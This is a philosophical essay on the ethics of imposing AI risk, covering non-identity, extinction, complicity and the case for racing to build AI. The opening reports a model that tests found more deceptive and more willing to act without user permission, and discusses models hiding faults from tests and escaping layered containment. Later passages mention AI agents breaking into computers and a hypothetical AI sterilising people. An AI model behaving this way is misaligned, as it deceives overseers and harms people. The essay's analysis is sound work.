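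Tests still have some use, because a bad result is informative even when a good one isn't. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without the user's permission. The same tests would have passed a model that hid its faults perfectly. Developers can also gather evidence that depends less on a model's cooperation, by studying its internal workings or checking records of what it did when it had no sign that it was being tested.

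Another approach is to rely less on knowing the model's goals. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If three layers of protection each have an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 per cent. But a model capable enough to escape from one layer may be capable enough to defeat the others, so the true figure could be close to 10 per cent. A safety case therefore has to give reasons to think the layers would not fail together.

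A duty to investigate therefore requires a developer to look for evidence that would probably have turned out differently if the model were dangerous, rather than just run many tests that a dangerous model would pass as easily as a safe one. Sometimes no such evidence may be available yet. Tenenbaum is lenient towards the husband who can't find out what he promised, but a developer that has run every test it can think of has less claim to leniency. The husband has no way to make sure he keeps his promise, whereas the developer can avoid endangering anyone with a model it can't assess by waiting for better tests or training a weaker model that existing tests can assess.

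## Affected people who cannot be identified

A laboratory that waits for better tests may learn how dangerous its model is but not whom it endangers. This is a problem for a theory of rights, because a right or a complaint has to belong to somebody.

We may be unable to name the person with the complaint for different reasons. She may already be alive, like the pedestrian a driverless car will hit next year, in which case she can object to the risk now, as can everyone else on the streets. She may not be born yet, but will be born whatever the company does. Or she may come to exist only because of what the company does.

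Moral constraints on imposing risk apply with little difficulty to future people who will be born anyway. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit says that he would be to blame if he left a man-trap on his land and it maimed a five-year-old ten years later, even though the child did not exist when he left it there. Similarly, if an AI agent damages the software that controls a dam, and the dam bursts ten years later, children born after the damage who drown have as good a complaint against the developer as their parents do.

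### The non-identity problem

Parfit is mainly concerned with people who would not have existed if a different choice had been made. In his example, a community has to choose between two energy policies. The Risky Policy would make people slightly richer for the next two centuries but carries dangers after that. The community chooses it, and two centuries later a catastrophe kills and injures thousands of people.

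The choice of energy policy also affects when people conceive, and so which children are born. Parfit notes that when a miners' strike made British television close down an hour early in 1974, it affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. An energy policy would affect far more, by changing whom people marry and when they have children. After two centuries, nobody alive under one policy would have been born under the other.

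1. If the community had chosen the Safe Policy, the people whom the catastrophe strikes would never have existed.
2. Their lives are worth living in spite of the catastrophe.
3. So the Risky Policy is not worse for them than the Safe Policy would have been.
4. A choice cannot be wrong if we know that it will be worse for nobody.
5. So it was not wrong to choose the Risky Policy.

This is the non-identity problem. Parfit rejects the fourth step, using an example in which we can afford only one of two medical programmes. One would treat pregnant women for a condition that handicaps the child they are carrying. The other would test women before they conceive and tell those with a different condition to wait two months, until it has gone. Each programme would result in 1,000 fewer handicapped children a year. Cancelling the treatment would be worse for particular children, but cancelling the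 tests would be worse for no child, because the women who waited would have had different children. Parfit still thinks the programmes are equally worthwhile, which seems right.

This preserves the objection to the Risky Policy but creates a problem for anyone who thinks we owe our duties to people. If nobody has a complaint, the only thing wrong with the policy is that it leads to a worse future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that many philosophers have therefore turned to impersonal theories, such as the view that we should aim for the greatest total wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. On that view, a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members all live well, a conclusion Parfit found repugnant.

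We also can't set the problem aside as rare. Parfit contrasts the Risky Policy with a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills thousands. He assumes that the same people would have been born anyway, so the technician made things worse for them. But if a trip to buy milk can change who is born, as MacAskill and Mogensen argue, so can staying late to check a tank. After two centuries, nearly everyone might owe their existence to the technician's laziness. There must be something wrong with the argument that people can never complain about a choice to which they owe their existence, because it would mean that hardly anyone in the distant future could complain about anything we do, including plain negligence.

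### A deployment that changes who is born

Suppose a country is choosing an AI system to run its electricity and water. The cheaper system would leave people slightly better off for a century, but during that time engineers would forget how to run the network by hand, and thousands would die when the system failed. A more expensive system would keep the engineers in practice. The choice would affect people's wages, where they live and what hours they work, and therefore which children are born. After a hundred years, almost no one alive would have been born under the other choice. The company that sold the cheaper system could argue that almost all of its victims owed their existence to the decision to buy it.

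Most fears about frontier models concern a much nearer future, and most of the possible victims are already alive. But if a model released today killed everyone in ten years, more than a billion of the dead would be children conceived after the release. Many of them would not have existed without it, since a widely used model changes the routines of millions of people and therefore which children they conceive. The reasoning of the non-identity problem then has the absurd implication that a twelve-year-old could complain about the release but his nine-year-old sister might not be able to.

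The company would also have later duties to the nine-year-old. Once she exists, failing to switch off a model that has become dangerous would leave her worse off than she would otherwise have been. But this duty applies only while the company can still switch the model off. If nobody had control after the release, we need to explain how the release itself could wrong her.

### Kumar's answer

The philosopher Rahul Kumar thinks the Risky Policy wrongs the people who live later because it puts them at serious risk. On his view, it would wrong them even if the catastrophe never happened, just as a driver who speeds past a child on a bicycle wrongs her even if he doesn't hit her.

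On Kumar's version of contractualism, we have to justify our principles to people under general descriptions, such as "pedestrian" or "patient", because we rarely know much about the individuals we affect. Risks are general in the same way. We estimate someone's risk of dying on a motorway from the proportion of its users who die there, whichever user she is. The Risky Policy likewise puts at risk whoever will be living then. In Kumar's example, a doctor tells a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving, because their child might otherwise have severe birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child. If they had taken the drug, they would have had a different child, but they still put this one at risk.

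He wants more than Parfit's impersonal objection because we usually think our duties to particular people take priority over other goals. If we owed future people nothing as individuals, a government could argue that its duty to protect present workers' jobs came before any concern for the climate.

The main objection is that the community, unlike a reckless driver, can know that its choice, the Risky Policy, won't be worse for anyone who later lives. Parfit describes a drunk driver whose victim loses a leg and so escapes conscription into a war in which he would have died. The driver is still to blame, since he couldn't have known that the crash would save the man's life. We leave a pedestrian's identity out of account because we don't know it, but since we do know that the later people would not otherwise exist, it is unclear why Kumar's general description should leave that out.

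Kumar replies that whether a choice is permissible depends on the reasons that people in a given position generally have, and that anyone living after the policy takes effect has reason not to want it to cut her life short. She may be glad to be alive and so unable to regret the policy wholeheartedly, but she can still blame the people who chose it for caring so little about anyone in her position.

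Another of Parfit's examples supports this reply. A fourteen-year-old girl has a child, to whom she gives a poor start in life, although she could have waited and had a different child when she was older. Another girl of the same age does the same because an illness is about to make her sterile. Both children have lives worth living, and neither could have had a better start, but only the girl who could have waited seems open to criticism. If a girl were excused simply because her child would not otherwise exist, neither would be open to criticism. Kumar can explain the difference, because he compares a principle with its alternatives. A principle requiring girls to wait would burden them fairly little, whereas a principle forbidding the other girl to have a baby would leave her childless for life. The community could have had the Safe Policy by accepting a slightly lower standard of living,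 so it has no better excuse than the girl who could have waited.

Kumar admits that later people's blame of the community is less personal than blame often is, because the community showed contempt for future people in general rather than for any particular person. This may not matter much in practice. If a builder uses weak concrete and a school collapses, he has wronged the pupils inside, even if they exist only because the new school brought their parents to the town where they met. An AI developer likewise owes precautions to whoever is there when its system fails.

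### Whether extinction wrongs the unborn

If a model killed everyone, the people who might have lived later would never exist to have a complaint. The laboratory would certainly have wronged the people it killed, but it is harder to say whether it would have wronged anyone else.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, another contractualist, thinks not. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to people now alive, and cause them psychological trauma. On her view, only the last two count, because they happen to people who exist and could reject a principle that allowed them. According to Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Finneron-Burns's view implies that a principle permitting extinction would be acceptable if it had no bad effects on living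 people against their will. So it would be wrong for a laboratory to kill everyone, but not for everyone to decide freely to have no children.

Frick has also argued that the loss of future people is not part of what makes extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that nothing in either theory rules out a claim to be brought into existence. But such claims would be very demanding. Contractualists compare complaints one at a time, and if missing out on a whole life is a loss, it seems greater than what a couple would lose by having a child they don't want. The couple would therefore have to have the child, and then perhaps another. It is more plausible that people who never exist lose nothing.

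Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On "equivalence views", such as Finneron-Burns's, extinction is bad or wrong only because of how it comes about. On "further-loss views", it is also bad that nobody is left afterwards. "Pro-extinctionists" think it would be better if we no longer existed, though most would condemn killing anyone to achieve this. Torres mainly asks what would be bad about extinction by AI, not what would be wrong with causing it. Torres favours an equivalence view but doubts that the scenario is realistic.

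If a superintelligence attacked us with drones or engineered germs, nearly everyone in all three camps would think the killing terrible. Torres adds that it might involve more suffering than other disasters, because the victims would know that nobody would outlive them. The camps disagree about less violent extinctions. Suppose a superintelligence used good arguments, without coercion, to convince everyone to stop having children, and the last people died about 120 years later. Equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection. Further-loss theorists would still call it a tragedy, and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

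Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people would live in the future if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a constant population of about five billion and lifetimes of 100 years. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 500 million future lives, compared with 8,000 present ones. Torres quotes Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, who think the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations rather than the billions of painful deaths.

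The two ways of counting can lead to different choices. Suppose a government must allow one of two projects. Project A has a 1 per cent chance of killing 99 per cent of humanity and leaving the rest to rebuild. Project B has a 0.9 per cent chance of killing everyone. A's expected death toll is about 79 million and B's is 72 million, so B is slightly better if only deaths matter. On Sagan's figures, though, B also has an expected loss of 4.5 trillion future lives. Most people would surely choose A. Contractualists can partly explain this without giving the unborn any claims, since people alive today have reason to want their children and their own life projects to outlast them.

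But counting future lives can also justify mass killing. If a laboratory believed that its model would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million, it could claim that this was worth killing nearly 500 million people. A moderate constraint gives way when the stakes are high enough, and with numbers this large they nearly always are. We can accept that losing all future generations would make extinction worse, and that governments have an extra reason to prevent it, without letting anyone endanger the living for the sake of people who may never exist.

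The objection that people would be killed also holds regardless of what replaces them. Torres notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". By that definition, a superintelligence could kill all of us without causing human extinction, because it would itself count as humanity. Someone who cares only about the survival of humanity in this sense might not mind our being replaced by machines, but each of the eight billion people would still have a complaint about being killed.

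### Rules that would forbid having children

One problem with denying that the unborn have claims is that, if people can still complain about the harms in their lives, the surest way to avoid wronging anyone is to have no children. D'Alessandro (2024) uses arguments of this kind in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* to warn that AI systems governed by standard versions of deontology may not be especially safe.

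One of them relies on a strong harm-benefit asymmetry, the view that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons to benefit them.

1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing the pain is a way of harming her, and causing the pleasure is a way of benefiting her.
3. It is wrong to harm someone unless the benefits are dramatically greater than the harms.
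4. The benefits of being born are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So it is wrong to have children.

This doesn't assume that life is bad. If a life contains 80 units of good and 20 of bad, and harms count five times as much as benefits, then its value is 80 − (5 × 20) = −20. If harms count only twice as much, its value is 80 − (2 × 20) = 40, and having the child is permissible. D’Alessandro considers lowering the weight on harms this way, but worries that the theory resembles consequentialism more as the weight approaches one.

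The other argument is that it is wrong to impose serious harms on people without their consent, and that having a child does this, because every life contains serious harms and nobody can consent to being born. Remaining childless, on this argument, imposes nothing on anyone.

Deontologists mostly think that a constraint limits what each agent does and doesn't require her to prevent others from breaking it, so an AI system that accepted these arguments would not necessarily kill us to stop us having children. But D'Alessandro thinks it could still be dangerous. If it expected people to use it to colonise the galaxy or create vast numbers of digital minds, it might disable or sterilise us first to avoid taking part. It might also persuade a few powerful leaders that nobody should reproduce, without breaking any of its rules.

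He doesn't claim that people who hold these theories have to favour extinction. Someone who discovered that her moral theory condoned it would probably decide that the theory was wrong, but we can't rely on an AI system to do the same. That is a good reason not to make an AI system follow such rules to the letter. The same reasoning may also seem to excuse developers, because if the rules against endangering people also forbid having children, the rules may be mistaken and developers needn't follow them either.

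D'Alessandro's arguments need stronger rules than the laboratories' critics need. A father who teaches his five-year-old to ride a bicycle will probably cause her some grazed knees and may cause a broken arm. She is too young to give valid consent, and the fun of cycling may not be dramatically greater than the pain. Forbidding the lessons would still be absurd. When the harms and benefits go to the same person and she can't decide for herself, clearly greater benefits can be enough to justify the harms. The strong asymmetry is far more plausible when one person is harmed so that another can benefit, as when a company profits from a system that endangers strangers.

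An opponent of having children could reply that the girl already exists and needs to learn, while a child nobody has conceived needs nothing. But if the argument depends on that difference, it is about creating people and doesn't change the rules for treating people who already exist.

It is harder to say whether Kumar's answer to the Risky Policy leads back to the same conclusion. He allows people to complain about a danger even if they would not otherwise have existed, so every child could seemingly complain to her parents about toothache and bereavement. But on his theory, a complaint succeeds only if some alternative principle would burden nobody as much. A principle against having children would heavily burden everyone who wants them, and most of the people it was meant to protect would have been glad to be alive. A principle against the Risky Policy would only slightly reduce people's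 prosperity, as would a principle requiring a safer design for the system that runs the electricity and water.

Even a sound argument against having children would not excuse a laboratory for endangering people who are already alive. According to Torres, David Benatar, probably the best-known philosopher to hold that procreation is wrong, accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children, and rejects any extinction that involves killing.

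### AI systems themselves

A laboratory may also put its own AI systems at risk, if they can be conscious or have interests that could be harmed. Mathias Risse, of Harvard University, explains that consciousness might depend on how a system is organised, in which case a sophisticated AI system could have it, or on biological mechanisms that no computer has. He doesn't expect philosophers to settle the matter soon. He thinks it would be a moral catastrophe to treat a conscious system as mere property, but he also warns that companies could use claims about "model welfare" to resist transparency. He advises avoiding gratuitously cruel designs, making companies disclose the basis for any such claims, and giving priority to protecting people unless there is strong evidence that AI systems have competing moral claims. This seems sensible, since little would be lost by taking some of these precautions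 even if no system can suffer. If a system can suffer, its developer could not excuse cruelty on the grounds that it created the system, any more than a parent could excuse cruelty to a child that way. But the victim might be hard to identify, because a company can run many copies of a model at once, merge it with another, or pause it and restart it years later.

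## Risks imposed by many agents at once

It can be as hard to say who imposes a risk as who bears it. Suppose someone releases a pathogen they designed with a frontier model. Engineers built the model, investors funded it, subscribers kept the developer in business, and rivals gave the developer a reason to hurry. A constraint limits what each agent may do, but everyone here except the person who released the pathogen can say that somebody else's choice killed the victims.

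### When somebody else completes the harm

Under an old legal doctrine, one person's free and deliberate act can break the chain of causation between another person's act and the harm that follows. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife has not killed the man her customer stabs with it. But if the customer told her what he wanted it for, she wronged the victim by selling it. The customer is no less guilty, because blame isn't a fixed quantity that the two must divide.

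An AI developer usually has no reason to suspect any particular user, but it can be nearly certain that some of its users mean harm. Suppose a model has 100 million users, ten of whom want to start an epidemic, and it raises each one's chance of success from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The risk to the public rises from about 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent. An epidemic would still require one of the ten to choose to start it, but the developer has made one about a hundred times more likely. People have much the same complaint against the developer as against the maker of a car with bad brakes, because both could foresee the danger and do something about it.

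Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a safeguard for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Developers should be able to argue strongly that using or stealing such a model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. So Anthropic thinks developers have to guard against the choices of both users and thieves.

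A developer has even less excuse when its own AI agent does the damage. Buddeberg (2026) writes in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that most philosophers assume AI systems can't bear responsibility, because they lack freedom and can't act on reasons. If that is right, no other responsible party intervened between OpenAI's actions and its agents' break-ins to the computers.

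### Contributions too small to notice

An AI company's employees, investors and customers might say that their contributions are too small to matter. The philosopher Jonathan Glover answered a similar excuse with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. On the second, each takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but each bandit can now say that he made no difference anyone would notice, because he took only one bean from each person.

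Small contributions to a risk add up in the same way. If an engineer's work raises the chance that a model will kill everyone by one in ten million, it adds 800 expected deaths, which is small only compared with the total expected toll.

An engineer at an AI company may reply that the company would otherwise have hired somebody just as good. That reduces the difference she makes, but she may still be complicit. A getaway driver takes part in a robbery even if another driver was waiting to replace her, whereas a doctor who treats a wounded robber doesn't, because her work doesn't serve the crime. An engineer who makes a dangerous model more capable is more like the driver, and one who tests whether it is dangerous is more like the doctor, although her tests may also help the company sell it.

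Buddeberg draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who argued that thinking only about individual liability leaves people too many excuses. They can say that they didn't know enough, that they were working for somebody else, or that competition left them powerless. Young held that everyone who helps sustain an unjust system, or benefits from it, shares responsibility for changing it. The philosopher Karl-Otto Apel thought that people are jointly responsible for finding such problems, discussing them in public, and making sure that somebody takes on solving them.

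This account describes a chatbot subscriber's obligations better than liability does, because no court could work out her share of the responsibility for an epidemic. But it is vague about when someone must refuse to take part. A chief executive who is endangering millions of people must do more than join a public discussion about the danger.

### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

Companies in a race have a better excuse, which is that by refusing to build a dangerous system they would make things worse. The replacement argument goes like this:

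1. If we don't build the system, a rival will.
2. The rival's system would be more likely to cause a catastrophe than ours.
3. If we build ours first, the rival's system will do no harm.
4. So we make a catastrophe less likely by building ours.
5. It is permissible to do whatever makes a catastrophe less likely.
6. So we may build it.

Someone who judges acts by their consequences will accept the fifth premise and ask only whether the first three are true. In an exchange on the LessWrong forum with Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, a commenter imagined someone at the company who puts the chance of doom at 15 per cent if Anthropic builds AGI and 30 per cent if another company does. On those figures, if exactly one of them will build it, a win for Anthropic means 1.2 billion fewer expected deaths.

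Samin replied that other companies won't, by default, give up on AGI because Anthropic already has it. Suppose Anthropic builds it first, and if that goes well, there is a chance *s* that a rival then builds its own with the same 30 per cent risk. The total risk is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30 × *s*

If the rival is certain to follow, the risk is about 40 per cent, which is higher than if Anthropic left the rival to build AGI alone. Anthropic reduces the risk only if *s* is below about 59 per cent. It might be that low if people could use the first AGI to defend themselves against later ones, but Anthropic would have to show this.

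The first premise, that someone else will build it, is also weaker than it looks. Another commenter guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, AGI would arrive five to ten years later, because nobody else was pursuing it as effectively. If so, the premise holds for each company on its own, but during those years it would not hold for the three together. The second premise can be true of only one company in a race, though every company can believe that it is the most careful.

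### Why a constraint blocks the argument

A deontologist can accept all these numbers and still reject the fifth premise. A constraint normally still applies even if a rival is about to do something worse. A commenter in the exchange with Samin describes an assassin who plans to kill two people but will spare one if you kill the other. If you do, you should still be prosecuted for murder.

Bernard Williams made a similar point in 1973 about a chemist called George, who opposes chemical and biological weapons but badly needs a job. A laboratory that researches these weapons offers him a position. If he refuses, it will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought that utilitarians would have to tell George to accept, and that they overlook the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions.

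The commenter who raised the assassin case defends such rules by their consequences. People are bad at predicting the remote effects of their actions, so they do better on the whole if they refuse to do certain things, and racing to build an extinction machine is an obvious example. Samin argues from ordinary professional ethics that, where safety is critical, you shouldn't keep shipping a technology if your own colleagues and chief executive give it a double-digit chance of causing human extinction. An engineer who thought her bridge had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing couldn't justify opening it to traffic by saying that a competitor's bridge would be worse.

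Another commenter objected that common sense already allows exceptions to moral rules, such as when people consent to a risk, and proposed a new exception. If a disaster may well happen anyway, you may increase the risk of it in some ways as long as you reduce it overall, after correcting for your own bias. But people in a race find it hard to correct for their own bias, especially if winning would make them rich.

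In Astral Codex Ten's *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander looks for a principle that would tell us which exceptions to make. He begins with the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Someone might correctly foresee that a particular assassination would do good, but far more people believe they can foresee such things than actually can, so everyone has to refuse. This suggests that we should act as we would want everyone to act. But it would be disastrous for Ukraine alone to abolish its army, even though war would end if every country did so.

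Alexander next tries the rule that you shouldn't be the first to break a norm that generally works. This rule lets Ukraine keep its army, but it would also let him publish mild misinformation for a good cause, because plenty of people online already do. The best rule he can find is that you shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so badly that cooperating would let your enemy take advantage of you.

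He thinks the norm against supporting AI companies has broken down, since those companies already have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. He tentatively concludes that people who support the more responsible companies aren't crossing a moral line. He thinks the same of campaigners for a pause who use the ordinary, rather grubby methods of mass politics. But he admits that the same reasoning would permit someone to become a concentration-camp guard if he expected to be only 90 per cent as brutal as his colleagues.

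This is a serious problem for the rule, and I think Alexander could avoid it by asking who gets hurt.

A company that joins an AI race endangers billions of people who aren't racing. Its rivals' behaviour may entitle it to compete hard with them, but doesn't justify putting bystanders at risk. Similarly, the brutality of other guards doesn't entitle a prison camp guard to hurt prisoners who have done nothing to him. Ukraine's case is different because its army fights invaders, who have little ground to complain that Ukraine didn't disarm.

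### The best case for racing

The company could reply that it is racing for the bystanders' sake. Suppose somebody has poisoned an unconscious man, who will probably die, and the only antidote has a 15 per cent chance of killing him. You may give it to him, because it is safer for him than doing nothing. This sacrifices nobody, whereas doing what the assassin wanted would sacrifice one person to save another. If the replacement argument's first three premises are true, the company's racing is like giving the antidote, because it cuts everyone's risk from 30 to 15 per cent. The company could justify this to each person. Steigleder's "normative inevitability" might also cover it, since he allows practices that protect everyone from a greater risk when no safer practice would.

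The guard could similarly tell each prisoner that he will beat them less than his replacement would have. But he could also take the job and beat nobody for as long as he could get away with it. We would believe he was there for the prisoners' sake only if he was also trying to get them out. In the same way, you may use a dangerous antidote only if there is no safer one, and an AI race has an obvious safer remedy, which is for everyone to stop.

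Unlike the poisoned man, the public is also awake and can be told about the risk. One commenter predicted worldwide riots if people learned that companies were creating minds with a double-digit chance of killing everyone, and doubted that they would calm down on hearing that other companies were already doing it. This prediction is speculation, but a company that claims to act for people's benefit should at least tell them what it believes. Samin says that if people at Anthropic accept figures like 15 and 30 per cent, they should say so and urge the American government to stop everyone, including Anthropic.

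### Carlsmith's choice

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he accepts much of the case against AI companies. He puts the chance that the technology they are building will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. Ideally, no single government would be in that position either, though he is less sure that this is feasible.

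Carlsmith doesn't think medical or economic benefits currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence. He suggests that even selfish people would probably do better to delay it for at least a few years while researchers learn how to make it safe. The only viable justification he sees for developing it now is that someone else might do so instead. He adds that people can abuse this justification, for example if they really just want to be involved.

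One argument for Anthropic stopping is that companies in a prisoner's dilemma should each follow the policy they want all of them to follow. Carlsmith replies in a footnote that some companies seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does. Their decisions aren't linked to Anthropic's in the way the argument requires, so it doesn't show that Anthropic should stop alone. This is a reasonable reply to the argument about policies, but the people at risk still have a claim against Anthropic, even if its rivals refuse to stop.

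Whether Carlsmith should work at Anthropic is a separate question. He thinks the company does more good than harm in expectation, but he doesn't base his decision on that. In another footnote, he says that someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, roughly speaking, to strengthen what it already does, although the good done by her particular work can outweigh this. Even then, taking the job might not be deontologically permissible. He doesn't try to settle that issue and instead relies on a reasonably strong intuition that at least some of the people he knows at AI companies are right to work there.

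Carlsmith isn't contradicting himself by taking a job at Anthropic, though one commenter found the decision incredible because his post reads like a justification for refusing. Someone can believe that no country should have nuclear weapons and still work on preventing her country's missiles from going off by accident. If his work makes Claude safer, he is more like a doctor who treats a robber than the robber's getaway driver. This wouldn't excuse a colleague whose job is to make Claude more capable. An intuition that people we know are acting acceptably is also weak evidence, because we seldom think our friends are doing something seriously wrong.

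Carlsmith also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race by itself, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original commitment to pause training temporarily if the growth of its models outstripped its "ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

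In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it. The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic (2026) adds that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had reached a dangerous level, that governments had been slow to act, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company to implement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards.

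Some commitments in the new policy depend on what competitors do. These commitments mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic describes as able to compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
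| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay when it is level with a careless competitor, the situation that people worried about a race fear most. Because the second commitment applies only if every competitor is careful, one reckless company can release all the others from it. If every leading company adopted the same policy, they could all race without breaking it, since each could truthfully say that the others weren't being careful. If they were all careful, the policy would give each of them a reason to remain so, but it would do less to make a careless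 industry careful.

An unconditional pledge can help start coordination, because rivals and governments can see a company making a sacrifice. But a company may abandon such a pledge just when the sacrifice becomes real. Semafor reports that one Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July, and the July version (2026) still had an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

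### The calls for a slower pace

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic did not offer to stop by itself. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had done so.

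In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI progress deliberately, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that no actor was willing to stop alone, so everyone had to coordinate to survive.

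In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He believes even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would admit them too.

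Whether evaluators would be enough depends on what the companies want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the usual comparison to a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so a promise to stop needs enforcement. But if each company would rather stop as long as the others did, they mainly need assurance that the others will stop, which evaluators could help to provide. A researcher who is afraid of dying may well want every company to stop, while an investor may want only the competitors to stop. Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so investors have a lot at stake.

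### Whether a duty to coordinate remains

Suppose two factories each pour enough poison into a river to make the water undrinkable. If only one stops, the people downstream are no better off, so perhaps its owner may keep polluting for now. But this excuse holds only while the other factory keeps polluting, so it gives him no reason to refuse if the other owner offers to stop too. He is also not entitled to wait for an offer. He is helping to prolong the emergency that his excuse relies on, so he owes it to the people downstream to try to end it.

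A duty to seek coordination can therefore hold even when a duty to stop alone does not. It also requires more than saying that coordination would be good, which is easy and may improve a company's reputation. A company could specify what training it would give up if named rivals did the same, help pay for inspections, and support laws that would bind it along with everyone else. Samin accuses Anthropic of lobbying against mandatory safety policies, though he doesn't identify his source. Amodei says the company has long advocated well-considered regulation. If Samin is right, Anthropic was obstructing the remedy while using its absence as an excuse.

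Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent AI companies from coordinating a pause. Companies can still ask governments for permission, and there are other good reasons to involve governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement to slow down could protect the leading companies from competition as well as the public from AI. That is a reason for someone else to write the terms, but it doesn't excuse the leading companies from seeking an agreement.

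Governments may also refuse to slow down. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Amodei had insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. China seems to have little reason to accept an agreement on those terms, so a sincere effort to reach one might require the American companies to risk some of their lead.

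A company whose specific offer was refused has a better case for continuing than one that never made an offer. But it would still have to show that its system would replace a more dangerous one rather than add to the danger. Sometimes a company can hold back without waiting for its rivals, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.
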